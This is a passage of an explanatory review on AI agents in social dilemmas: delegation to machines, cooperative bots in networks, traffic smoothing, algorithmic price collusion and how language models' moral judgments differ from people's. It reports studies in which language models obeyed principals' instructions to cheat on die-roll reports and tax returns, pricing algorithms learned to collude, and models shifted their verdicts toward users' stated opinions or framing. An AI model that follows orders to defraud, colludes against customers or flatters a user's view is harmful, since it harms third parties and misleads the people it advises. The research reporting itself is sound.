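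The ban worked best at the end of the request. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 mostly refused to cheat whichever message was used and wherever it was placed, but the other three models still cheated in most cases unless the ban came at the end. In the tax task, the milder messages also worked on most models when placed after the principal's request. Developers would like to write one general rule against dishonesty, but to use the most effective method, they would have to foresee each kind of fraud and attach a separate ban to the requests that might involve it.

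GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the other three models from 2024, and their developers have since replaced all of them, so the percentages don't show how often a current model would comply. The three newer models responded less to the warnings than GPT-4 did, so the problem may not shrink with each new model. The findings about people should hold for longer, because they depend on what people are willing to ask for and what other people are willing to do.

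A principal can also cheat without giving instructions, by picking an agent with a record of dishonesty. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues showed participants how different agents had reported die rolls in the past. Participants preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. But after trying all the options, 74 per cent of participants in both the die-roll and tax studies said they would rather do the task themselves in future. These tasks were small and rather dull, and people may feel differently about filing a real tax return.

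### Help that removes the need to cooperate

People can also hand a machine just one part of a task, such as avoiding a crash, and this can change how they treat each other in the rest of it. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), 300 participants drove small robot cars over the internet. Each pair played ten rounds, in which their cars approached each other on a single-lane road. A driver could leave the road to let the other pass, but this cut the car's speed by 75 per cent, and participants earned less the later they arrived.

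Economists call this the game of chicken. As an invented example, suppose a driver gets 10 points for a clear run, 6 for giving way, and nothing for a crash. Two drivers who always give way get 6 each. If they take turns, one gets 6 and the other 10 each time, so they average 8 each, which is the best they can do together.

Automatic steering could swerve at the last moment if neither driver has, at a loss of 3 points to each. Going straight would then earn 10 if the other driver gives way and 7 if he does not, while giving way would still earn 6. Neither driver would have a reason to give way, so both would go straight and get 7 each, one point less than they would average by taking turns.

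Automatic braking instead stops the car once, at a fixed distance from the other car, and leaves the drivers to decide who goes first. Shirado and colleagues compared both kinds of assistance, and let half of the pairs in the main experiment send each other two messages, "Go ahead" and "Thank you!"

| Assistance | Rounds with turn-taking, no messages | Rounds with turn-taking, messages allowed |
|---|---|---|
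| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Messages greatly increased turn-taking among players who steered for themselves. Players with automatic steering seldom used messages, and they drove so fast that they often passed each other before they could read one.

Drivers with automatic steering still earned more than anybody else, including pairs who took turns. When messages were available, they averaged 65.4 cents a round, compared with 55.8 cents without assistance. They arrived sooner, had fewer collisions, and didn't have to slow down to work out what the other driver wanted. The loss was clearer when cars had both kinds of assistance. Stopping and then swerving automatically was so slow that players would have earned the most by taking turns, but they seldom did. Being let through made people more satisfied with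 the other driver, but earning more did not.

When Shirado and colleagues turned off automatic steering after five rounds in a supplementary experiment, players did not give way significantly more often in the remaining five. Only 15 pairs took part, and five rounds is a short time to build trust, so players may just have needed longer to change their behaviour. In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with 240 participants who drove either physical robot cars or virtual ones. Physical cars encouraged people to communicate and return favours, but automatic steering outweighed this effect.

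### What makes delegation help or harm

Explicit instructions made people more generous in the air-conditioning game but less honest in the die-roll task, so deciding in advance is not enough to ensure good conduct. A plausible explanation is that distance from the act weakens both temptation and guilt. In the air-conditioning game, programming the car reduced the temptation to be selfish. In the die-roll task, most people were already honest without a machine, presumably because lying felt wrong, and delegating made it feel less wrong. If so, delegation would help most when people behave badly on impulse and do the most harm when only conscience keeps them honest.

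The incentives differed as well. A driver who leaves the air conditioning off may hope that others will do the same and everyone will benefit, but an honest die roller gets nothing in return. A better test would give some groups in the collective-risk game a dial that runs from "protect the group" to "maximize my profit" and give other groups explicit settings. If vagueness makes people behave worse, the groups with the dial should miss the target more often.

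The wording of the instruction matters, and designers control it. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that let people claim not to know how the machine will interpret their instructions, and always giving people the option of doing the task themselves. For example, rent-setting software could have landlords specify whether it may coordinate prices with competitors, instead of offering them a button for higher revenue. Some landlords would still allow it, just as a quarter of participants wrote dishonest rules, but many would not.

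It should also be possible to correct a machine without losing the benefit of planning ahead. People programmed their cars generously even when they could change their minds, and the groups in Terrucha and colleagues' study would have reached the target more often if someone could have added to the account near the end. But a principal who can intervene to rescue the group could also use that power to punish it. A compromise would let principals raise their agents' contributions during the game but not lower them.

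No such adjustment replaces the human agents who refused to cheat. When a company delegates to employees, some of them will object to a dishonest order, and a company that replaces them with obedient software loses that check. Making principals liable for what their machines do would restore some of the deterrent, but a court would also need to know what the principal wanted in order to punish deliberate fraud. A written rule to report every roll of one as a six would show that he wanted false reports, while a dial turned to "maximize profit" shows only that he wanted more money.

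## Can a small number of machines make a whole group more efficient?

In most of the delegation experiments, every player had their own agent. A group might need far fewer machines, because people respond to their neighbours and can pass on a machine's effects. How well this works depends on the group's problem, since people who all want the same outcome but can't find it need different help from people who each gain by free-riding.

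### Three bots that make mistakes

Suppose 20 people each control one point in a network and choose one of three colours for it. The group succeeds when no two connected points have the same colour, and the sooner it finishes, the more everyone earns. Nobody gains by holding out, so this is a coordination problem. It is hard because each person can see only the colour of their own point and the colours of the points connected to it.

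Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people for 230 of these games. In most games, three bots took the places of three people. A bot changed colour when this reduced conflicts with its neighbours, and otherwise kept its colour. Some bots also picked a colour at random in 10 or 30 per cent of their moves. The researchers put the bots at the best-connected, least-connected or random points.

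Groups without bots solved 20 of 30 games within the five-minute limit, with a median time of 232 seconds. Groups with bots at the best-connected points that moved randomly 10 per cent of the time solved 17 of 20, with a median time of 103 seconds, 56 per cent less. None of the other eight combinations of randomness and position differed significantly from groups without bots.

A smaller example shows why random moves can help. Four people stand in a line, each connected to the next, and each chooses one of two colours.

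| | Ann | Ben | Cat | Dan | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | green | orange | orange | green | Ben and Cat |
| Ben changes at random | green | green | orange | green | Ann and Ben |
| Ann responds | orange | green | orange | green | none |

At the start, Ben and Cat each have one conflict whichever colour they choose, and Ann and Dan have none. Nobody can improve their own position, so the group is stuck. Ben's random change moves the conflict to Ann, who can fix it.

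Too much randomness undoes such progress. Bots with 30 per cent randomness shortened the conflicts that nobody could resolve alone but created more conflicts overall. Bots that never moved at random reduced the number of conflicts but prolonged these deadlocks. At 10 per cent, a bot made a random choice about once every 15 seconds, which probably gave its neighbours time to settle in between. At this level, deadlocks became rarer even between people not connected to a bot. The bots did about as well as three points that the researchers had fixed in colours from a known solution. However, people were less satisfied with neighbours who made more random choices.

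With nine combinations to test, there was roughly a one-in-eight chance that at least one would look this good by luck. But a test of all the conditions together also found a difference, and in a further experiment with 340 people, groups finished about as fast when they knew about the bots. The bots helped most in networks with few possible solutions. Their randomness also seems to matter more than their resemblance to people. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe a group-formation game in which bots trained on human behaviour adapted slowly, and mixed groups did worse than all-human or all-bot groups.

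### Machines that cooperate, obey or imitate

An occasional random move by a machine does little for a group of free-riders, because each of them would go back to free-riding. The machine has to change what people gain by contributing. *Can AI make society less selfish?* (Kish, 2026) announced research by Christoph Adami and a colleague at Michigan State University in which AI agents "override natural human greed" in a public goods game. The players were simulated strategies, so no human greed was involved, but the simulation is still useful for comparing incentives.

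Michigan State University's *Study asks* describes three versions. In the first, the machines always cooperated, but this did not change how the players behaved. In the four-player game with a multiplier of 1.6, a player who contributes 10 still loses 6, no matter how much a machine contributes.

In the second version, players controlled whether the machines cooperated. They had the machines contribute and kept their own money. The arithmetic also predicts this if the machine has its own funds, because its contribution of 10 then brings the player 4 at no cost to her. According to the university, this version made matters worse than before. The arithmetic does not explain why, since the player's own contribution costs her no more than it did without the machine. In the collective-risk experiments on delegation, by contrast, an agent spent its owner's tokens, so its contributions cost her.

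The machines in the third version imitated the players, and cooperation took hold more easily. Suppose one of the three other players is a machine that copies what a particular person does. If she pays in 10, the machine does too, and her share of the resulting pool is 20 × 1.6 ÷ 4 = 8. She now loses 2 by contributing instead of 6. With two such machines her share is 12, and she gains 2. In general, if *m* machines copy her,

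contributing pays if multiplier > number of players ÷ (1 + *m*)

With four players and no machine copying her, a person gains by contributing only if the multiplier exceeds 4. If one machine copies her, it only has to exceed 2. The effect is weaker when several people share a single machine. If the machine copies one of three people at random, each person's contribution adds a third of a machine's contribution on average, so the multiplier must exceed 3.

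Machines that cooperate unconditionally can reduce people's contributions when the group only has to reach a target, because contributions beyond the target are wasted. FARI (2024), a Brussels institute for AI, describes a model of a collective-risk dilemma in which some players adapt and others behave in a fixed, machine-like way. The adaptive players compensated for the machines' behaviour, and when the risk of disaster was high, they cooperated much less if the machines were cooperative.

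### Cooperative bots among real people

Many people contribute more when others do, so a generous bot might still lead them to give more. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, tested this in networks of 24 players, each with five neighbours. They added artificial players that contributed either everything or nothing, and placed them so that nearly every person was next to one.

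People responded to what their neighbours gave, but were as likely to contribute less beside a low contributor as more beside a high one. A generous artificial player benefited only its direct neighbours. Suri and Watts had suggested why cooperation might not spread as coordination does. When a player in a colouring game changes colour, a neighbour may have to change too, which affects the next player, but someone with a generous neighbour in a public goods game can simply keep the extra money.

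Cooperative bots need to reach many people directly. Tsvetkova and colleagues conclude that a few undercover cooperators can raise contributions if they are well spread out, but not if they share the same neighbours. In another experiment they review, people knew that some players were artificial but not which ones. Cooperation rose slightly among the bots' direct neighbours but did not increase significantly across the network. Even reaching everyone may not be enough, since the bot's behaviour made little difference in the groups of four that Mutzner and colleagues studied.

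Bots can do more by changing who interacts with whom. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, had groups of 16 people play 30 rounds. A player who cooperated paid 5 cents per neighbour, and each neighbour received 10 cents. In each round, some players had a chance to make or break a connection. The researchers then gave every person one bot as a neighbour. Bots that always cooperated or played tit-for-tat did not stop cooperation from declining. Other bots cooperated and also offered people extra chances to change their connections.

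| What the bots offered | Cooperating at the start | Cooperating at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A connection to make or break, chosen at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new connection to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to cut off a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Introducing people to cooperators failed because it gave defectors new people to exploit. Cutting connections reduced what defectors could earn. A cooperator with five cooperating neighbours earns 25 cents a round, and a defector in the same position earns 50. If three of those neighbours leave, the defector earns only 20. In the groups where bots helped people cut off defectors, cooperators gradually came to earn more than defectors.

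Part of the benefit came from having more choice of partners, since random offers were enough to halt the decline. All three kinds of offer raised the share of pairs who could change their connection in a round from 5 to 16 per cent. Each condition had only eight groups, but the rise from 60.4 to 79.4 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance.

Sixteen bots is not a small number for a group of 16 people, although together they had only about as many connections as three people. Shirado and Christakis therefore also tested a single bot with five connections. It dropped neighbours who had defected and linked itself to cooperators. If a cooperating neighbour was connected to a defector, the bot suggested cutting that connection. If all of a cooperating neighbour's connections were to cooperators, it suggested adding another. The bot substantially increased cooperation in groups of 16. By the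 end, more than half of its actions were introductions. These had failed when bots offered nothing else, but they worked here because the bot made them only to people who had cooperated.

### How many bots are enough?

More bots are not always better. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, model a network in which people tend to copy neighbours who are doing well. A cooperator pays a cost *c* to give each neighbour a benefit *b*. Some bots in the network reward cooperators and give defectors nothing, much as tit-for-tat would. If each person has *k* neighbours, cooperators outnumber defectors in the long run when

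share of bots > (*k* × *c*/*b* − 1) ÷ (*k* − 1)

Neutral bots, which give nothing to anyone, can also help. They take up places that defectors might otherwise occupy, so a cooperator has fewer people to support and fewer who can exploit her. The share of neutral bots required is the result above divided by *c*/*b*. These are the minimum shares when everyone has four neighbours:

| Cost as a share of the benefit | Bots that reward cooperation | Neutral bots |
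|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 7% | 22% |
| 0.50 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 67% | 89% |

A small number of bots is therefore enough only if cooperators give up little relative to the benefit they provide. Even in an easy case, where they gave up about 0.29 units for each unit of benefit, simulated cooperation was highest when bots made up 40 to 50 per cent of the network. Above that share, bots separated cooperators from each other and kept defectors from seeing anyone worth copying.

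The condition for cooperation depends on the difference between how a bot treats cooperators and defectors. A bot that gives generously to both does no more for cooperation than a neutral one, which fits the failure of the always-cooperating machines in Adami's simulation.

The model may also explain why the tit-for-tat bots failed in the 2020 experiment. The cost there was half the benefit, and people began with about 5.4 neighbours. One of those neighbours was a bot, which is 18 per cent, but the formula requires about 39 per cent. The comparison is rough because the experimental network was irregular and kept changing. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that real people may not update their behaviour as the model assumes.

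### One smoothly driven car

Traffic on a busy road can stop without an accident or a lane closure. A driver slows slightly, the driver behind reacts late and brakes harder, and the slowdown grows as it passes back through the line. If each driver loses 10 per cent more speed than the one ahead, a drop of 2 km/h grows to about 13 km/h after 20 cars and 35 km/h after 30.

An automated car can damp this wave by leaving a larger gap and driving at a steady speed close to the average. When the car ahead brakes, the automated car uses up some of the gap and slows only a little. If it passes on a quarter of that 13 km/h dip, the driver behind slows by only about 3 km/h. Over the next 20 cars, the slowdown grows back to a dip of 23 km/h, so a long line of traffic needs steady cars at intervals along it.

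Stern, Cui and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* by having more than 20 cars follow each other around a circular track, where stop-and-go waves formed without any obstruction. Controlling the speed of a single car damped the waves, and fuel use fell by up to about 40 per cent. But a circular track favours this method, because the controlled car meets the wave on every lap and no other driver can change lanes to take the gap in front of it.

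In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium ran a harder test on a motorway, driving 100 cars with modified cruise control on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, while roadside cameras tracked the surrounding traffic. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat et al., 2023) reports that one controlled car in one of the four lanes reduced the swings in speed around it. This is good evidence that the method can work outside a test track, but much weaker evidence about how much fuel or time 100 such cars would save across a whole motorway.

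Passengers give up little when their car drives steadily, and they benefit from less braking. They may dislike seeing other drivers pull into the gap ahead, but a car that closes the gap to please its passengers can no longer absorb the traffic wave.

### Sending some cars the long way round

Changing routes inconveniences the people in the car more. Suppose 100 drivers can take a long road, which always takes 66 minutes, or a short one, which takes 0.6 minutes for every car on it. Even with everyone on it, the short road takes only 60 minutes, so nobody chooses the long one. Now suppose some of the cars are automated and their operator sends them down the long road.

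| Cars sent the long way | Trip on the short road | Trip on the long road | Total for all 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 min | – | 6,000 min |
| 10 | 54 min | 66 min | 5,520 min |
| 20 | 48 min | 66 min | 5,160 min |
| 45 | 33 min | 66 min | 4,785 min |

Sending ten cars the long way adds 6 minutes to each passenger's trip, or 60 minutes in total, and saves the other 90 drivers 6 minutes each, or 540 minutes in total. Total travel time is lowest when 45 cars take the long road. When everyone drives selfishly, the total is about 25 per cent higher than that minimum, which is the price of anarchy in this example.

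Only the passengers in the diverted cars bear the burden. If the operator rotated the diversions so that each of the 100 cars went the long way one day in ten, the average trip would last 55.2 minutes, and everyone would spend less time travelling than the original 60 minutes, on average. But on her day for the long route, a passenger could save about 11 minutes by switching to an app that ignored the scheme. The arrangement is itself a social dilemma, so the operator would need some way to keep people in it, such as a lower fare on long days.

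Diverting a small share of cars may also achieve nothing. Suppose the long road takes only 42 minutes. Selfish drivers then spread out until both roads take the same time, with 70 cars on the short road and 30 on the long one. If ten automated cars move to the long road, the short one briefly becomes faster, and ten human drivers leave the long road to take their place. Human drivers replace each of the first 30 diverted cars in this way, so the total travel time stays the same. Diverting another car reduces the total only once every car on the long road is automated.

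A company with a large fleet can benefit from diverting some of its own cars. In the original example, each car that leaves the short road saves every remaining car 0.6 minutes. A company with 12 cars on that road would lose 6 minutes by diverting one but save a total of 6.6 minutes for the other 11, while a person with only one car would lose the 6 minutes and save nothing.

### Pricing software that serves its owners

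Size and quick responses can also help machines work against everyone else. Two rival petrol stations are cooperating when they both keep prices high. Each could take customers from the other by charging less, but both earn more if neither does, and their customers pay more as a result.

Suppose the two stations together sell 10,000 litres a day at a profit of 5 cents a litre. If both add 10 cents to the price and sales fall to 9,000 litres, their combined profit rises from €500 to €1,350. Customers pay an extra €900 for the fuel they still buy and lose roughly €50 in value from the trips they give up. The stations gain €850 and customers lose about €950, so the total falls by about €100. Most of the customers' loss is a transfer to the owners, which a measure of efficiency alone would not show.

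Software can learn to keep prices high without being told to collude. In Q-learning, a common method in simulations, a program tries different prices and keeps updating its estimate of the long-run profit from each one, given recent prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found that such programs learned to charge more than competitive prices without communicating. They sustained the high prices by punishing a price cut with cuts of their own and then gradually raising prices again. Software can match a price cut within minutes, so a rival gains almost nothing from a cut that might have won it customers for a week if people set the prices.

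This resembles tit-for-tat, which supports cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Responsive machines make it easier for the players to cooperate, which is bad for society when the players are sellers and the buyers are outside the game.

Tsvetkova and colleagues report that in experiments with small markets, learning algorithms often colluded more than human sellers did, and that markets mixing the two were more collusive than markets with only human sellers. They say software can also help a cartel by predicting demand. When a seller's sales drop, better predictions help it tell whether demand has weakened or a partner has secretly cut prices.

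Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They had no record of which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices, which may be wrong for some stations. Stations that appeared to adopt the software increased their profit margins only if they had competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted it. Weaker competition is a more likely explanation than better demand prediction, which should also have raised margins at stations without competitors.

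### Who places the machines

A few bots need somebody to give them either the right positions in the network or the power to change its connections. Hubs are good positions for coordination because a hub's choice affects many people at once. They can also be good for cooperation. In simulations that Tsvetkova and colleagues review, prosocial bots had stronger effects at the centre of networks in which a few members have most of the connections. Where everyone has a similar number of connections, bots do better when spread out. Either way, choosing the positions requires a map of the network, which a social media company has but its users usually don't.

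The company could use the same positions for its own purposes, for example by having a bot offer people a chance to drop the company's critics instead of free-riders. Shirado and Christakis warn that even well-meant changes to people's connections could produce echo chambers. Their method also disadvantages the people whom others cut off, some of whom may have defected only because their neighbours did.

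People can object to such uses more easily if they know which members are bots. When one person plays one bot, the person may cooperate less if told it is a bot, which gives the bot's owner a reason to hide that fact. Neither of Shirado and Christakis's experiments showed such a reason, since the colouring bots still helped when people knew about them, and people still cut off defectors when they could see that a bot had suggested it.

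## Where do machine and human moral judgments differ?

The bots that helped people drop free-riders followed rules that their designers had written. Most of a language model's moral judgments come from its training, so researchers have to find out what they are by testing it. Their studies often mix up four things:

- what a model calls right
- what it predicts people will do
- what it does itself
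- what people think a machine ought to do

For example, a model might call lying wrong, predict that most people would lie to spare a friend's feelings, and still fill in a false tax return when its principal asks. Its users might think that a machine should never lie. A test of only the model's stated judgments, its predictions about people, its actions, or its users' expectations can miss moral divergence in the other three.

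### Reporting a friend

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked six language models three questions about each crime in a set of scenarios: is it right to report it, do people report it, and do you report it? In each scenario, someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary, at one of four levels of seriousness, committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The models, from 2024 and 2025, were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B and a DeepSeek-V3 model.

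On average, the models answered more than 90 per cent of the time that reporting the crime was right, and about as often that they would report it themselves. But they predicted that people would report only about half of the crimes. When the witness's best friend had burgled a house, o3-mini answered that reporting him was right and explained this mostly in terms of fairness. It then predicted that people would not report him and explained this mostly in terms of loyalty. Across the models, a closer relationship between the witness and the offender lowered how often they predicted people would report much more than it changed the other two answers.

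The models predicted that people would protect their friends but gave little weight to this in their own decisions, so their preference for reporting did not come from a failure to learn how people behave. The later stages of training, which steer a model towards answers people approve of, may contribute to this. Tests on versions of the open model OLMo gave some support to that explanation.

The study gives weaker evidence about real witnesses. The models' predictions matched four people's judgments of 80 of the scenarios well, but those people judged whether someone *should* report each crime, and nobody observed what witnesses do. "Do you report it?" is also a strange question for a chatbot, which has no friends and does not witness crimes. A model may interpret it as asking what is right, in which case the close match between the two answers is weak evidence of how the model would act.

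### Choosing between two patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people who had answered the same questions in earlier experiments. Each question described two patients and one donor kidney. The nine models, all from 2024 and 2025, included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3.

When one patient had the better claim in every respect, more than 90 per cent of people typically chose that patient, and the models did too. People and models differed when the considerations conflicted. In one experiment, 289 people compared patients who were young or old, rare or frequent drinkers, and healthy or in remission from skin cancer. People generally gave age more weight than drinking, but they might choose an older patient if the younger one drank frequently and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always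 chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 always chose the one who drank less often.

This kind of rule is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order. The most important attribute decides, and the others matter only when there is a tie. Under the DeepSeek models' rule, a 30-year-old would always get the kidney over a 70-year-old, however many other disadvantages the younger patient had.

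The models also weighed some facts differently than people did. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependents, whereas most people favoured those with more. In a set of cases chosen because they divide people, the models put more weight than people did on the years of life gained and on how many hours the patient would work after the transplant, and less on obesity and on how long the patient had waited.

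The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's. On 14 questions about age, drinking and dependents, 17.3 per cent of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6.2 per cent of each model's answers over 60 repetitions. Dickerson and colleagues argue that the spread of one model's answers should be compared with the spread of opinion in a population, because an institution would use one model for many patients. This is a good reason to care about the result, but it does not show that a model is more rigid than an individual doctor, who might also repeat herself if asked 60 times.

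Indecision gives a fairer comparison, because a single person can be undecided. When Dickerson and colleagues let respondents choose to flip a coin, people used this option across nearly all the questions, while most models almost never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin more often than the other models but still much less often than people. Replacing the coin with options such as "I need more information" changed the rate for some models, but all remained decisive.

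Training on human choices helped only partly. The researchers trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on further decisions by the same people. When the coin was an option, the most improved model, Qwen 3 14B, predicted 66 per cent of the decisions, up from 45 per cent before training. A simple decision tree trained only on these data predicted 64 per cent. The trained models did choose the coin, but more than 60 per cent of their coin choices were in cases that people had decided themselves, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases in which people had flipped it.

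### The same reasons in a different order

Some disagreements between models and people may depend on how a researcher words the question. Takemoto (2024) put the Moral Machine's crash dilemmas to language models, all of which newer models have since replaced. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found problems in how that study generated its dilemmas, built a more balanced set, and made small changes to the prompts that kept their meaning. Such changes can alter how closely a model seems to agree with people, so an agreement score means little unless it stays similar when the prompts are reworded.

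Models' judgments are more stable in easy cases. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) asked five frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 2026, whether someone may pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from five workers towards one. All five permitted it and labelled their reasoning utilitarian.

Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of stability in recent models, reported in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*. They simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas with one model from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and three from 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. In one dilemma, a user with little money needs supplies for a charity event and finds cheap ones made in sweatshops. Buying them would let the charity afford enough supplies, but the money would support abusive employers. The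 user gave the reason in favour and the reason against in either order, in one message or two.

Reversing the order of the two reasons changed whether the model recommended the action in 13 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The models tended to give more weight to the second reason, but this effect was statistically significant only when the reasons came in separate messages. Putting both reasons into one message instead of two also changed the recommendation in 10 to 24 per cent of cases.

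When the user stated an opinion, the GPT model and both Gemini models moved towards it by an average of 2 to 6.5 per cent of the scale, but there was no significant effect on Claude. Irrelevant remarks, such as a comment on the nice weather, did not affect any of the four models, and most changed their advice readily when the user mentioned a relevant new fact.

Tennant and colleagues compare a model that changes its verdict with the order of the reasons to one that gets different answers for 3 + 1 and 1 + 3. This comparison is too strong for conversations, where, as the researchers acknowledge, order can hint at what matters to the user. A user who brings up sweatshops only after hearing the advice may be showing that sweatshops trouble her. The researchers also chose dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree, where a small influence is enough to reverse a recommendation. Still, an adviser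 should probably ask the user what she meant instead of silently giving more weight to her latest message.

None of this shows that models are less stable than people, because the test compares each model only with itself. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) says that people's moral judgments also shift with the order and wording of a question, and that it is unsettled whether models' judgments shift more. A 2025 paper by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, cited in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, provides some evidence that they do, reporting "amplified cognitive biases" in models' moral decisions.

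More consistent verdicts are also not necessarily better ones. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), training a model to argue about moral questions cut the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the options from 14.3 to 6.6 per cent. But in 44 per cent of cases, down only from 45, the model still sided with the narrator whichever party to the quarrel told the story. It also accepted the user's framing slightly more often than before. The choice of narrator seems to affect other models' verdicts too. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the perspective in an everyday dilemma reversed the verdict in more than a fifth of cases, about twice as often as edits meant to make the narrator look better or worse.

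### Acting when ethics costs money

Answers to moral dilemmas may not predict conduct, and in older models they only weakly predicted other answers. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2024 study in which Nunes and colleagues tested two models from 2023, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The values the models endorsed in the abstract explained between 1 and 10 per cent of the variation in their judgments of concrete cases, compared with 17 to 38 per cent in people. People's stated principles are therefore not a reliable guide to their judgments either.

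Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, tested what models choose when doing right costs them something. In one of their games, a model runs an AI company and decides each month whether to train its product on data that violate users' privacy. If there are 100 new users to win, the two companies get:

| | Competitor respects privacy | Competitor violates privacy |
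|---|---|---|
| **Model respects privacy** | 50 each | Model 25, competitor 75 |
| **Model violates privacy** | Model 75, competitor 25 | 30 each |

The companies face a prisoner's dilemma, and the table leaves out the users' lost privacy. In other games, the models could break a contract that required them to pool earnings with a business partner, or make a cleaning product that harms the environment. Backmann and colleagues also ran each kind of game in a neutral version without a moral story, and as a public goods game. They did not tell the models what goal to pursue.

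They scored each of nine models, from 2024 and 2025, by how often it cooperated or what share of its money it contributed. These are five of the nine:

| Model | Neutral version | With a moral context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0% | 8% |

All nine models cooperated more in the moral context, but none cooperated consistently. They cooperated less when low earnings could eliminate them from the game. In most models, cooperation was highest when they had signed a contract with a partner and lowest when the victims were users who took no part in the game.

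The score is harsh on models that retaliate. Half of the opponents always defected, so a model that played tit-for-tat would score nearly 100 per cent against the cooperators and close to zero against the defectors, or little more than 50 per cent overall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 per cent may reflect a similar strategy, since it matched its opponents' behaviour more closely than any other model did. Many people also play tit-for-tat, and few would call it immoral to stop paying a partner who keeps cheating. Retaliation is a much worse excuse for violating customers' privacy, because the customers did not cheat anyone. It also does not explain the behaviour of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, which seldom cooperated with anybody.

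In a check on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, rewording the instructions changed the scores by only about 2 percentage points on average. These two models' behavior may therefore be less sensitive to wording than the verdicts in many moral tests, though the check covered only two set-ups.

The die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues measure how machines and people differ morally, since the models obeyed orders to cheat much more often than the human agents did. A survey of what models call right would not reveal this difference in obedience. Backmann and colleagues compared models only with each other, so their results do not measure how machines differ from people.

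### What people expect of a machine

People may hold machines to different norms from those they apply to each other. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) builds on an account by Bello and Malle, in which a norm requires or forbids a kind of behaviour in a certain context and has both a force and a prevalence in a community. On this account, a community could apply the same norm to people and machines but give it more force for one of them. For example, it might forgive a panicking driver who swerves into a cyclist but not a self-driving car whose designers had years to plan the manoeuvre.

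People can expect a machine to do something without thinking that it should. Myers and Everett's participants, for example, expected machine advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones but distrusted utilitarian advisers. A designer who mistook this expectation for a preference would therefore build a machine that people trust less.

Moral Turing tests measure whether people can tell a machine's moral judgments from a person's, and some also measure which judgments people agree with. In one such test, cited by Dickerson and colleagues, Garcia and colleagues found that people can recognise a machine's moral reasoning from its language and may discount decisions they believe an AI made. Other studies that Dickerson and colleagues review found that people often rate a model's moral advice as more balanced or empathetic than human advice, but are still reluctant to give machines moral authority.

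These findings are compatible if people react to the source of a moral judgment as well as to its content. Researchers can separate the two effects by independently varying who wrote the judgment and who readers are told wrote it, as Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues did with partners in the prisoner's dilemma. If readers agree less with the same paragraph when they think a machine wrote it, the gap reflects their reaction to the source, not a difference between human and machine judgment. That reaction may still be reasonable, since a reader may want moral advice from someone who has had to live with similar choices, or who will answer for the advice if it turns out badly.

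### When is a difference a mistake?

A model whose judgments differ from those of most people in a study may match the judgments of people elsewhere. The Moral Machine's respondents differed by region in how strongly they favoured the young, and Dickerson and colleagues' human data come mostly from Western, educated and fairly rich populations. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* makes a similar point about loyalty, which many people in East and South Asia treat as a duty and not merely a temptation to overlook wrongdoing. A model that nearly always reports the witness's brother is consistent, but its answers in effect favour one side of a disagreement between cultures.

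Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, argue that because reasonable people hold different moral views, researchers have no definitive right answers to mark a model against. They would judge a model by whether its reasoning is reasonable and consistent. Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues, in *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, add that even inconsistency can be justified if the model has a recognisable moral or contextual reason for it and makes that reason plain. For example, different customs could justify a model giving different advice in two countries about reporting a brother, but it would be much harder to defend advice that changed because the user mentioned the brother in her second message instead of her first.

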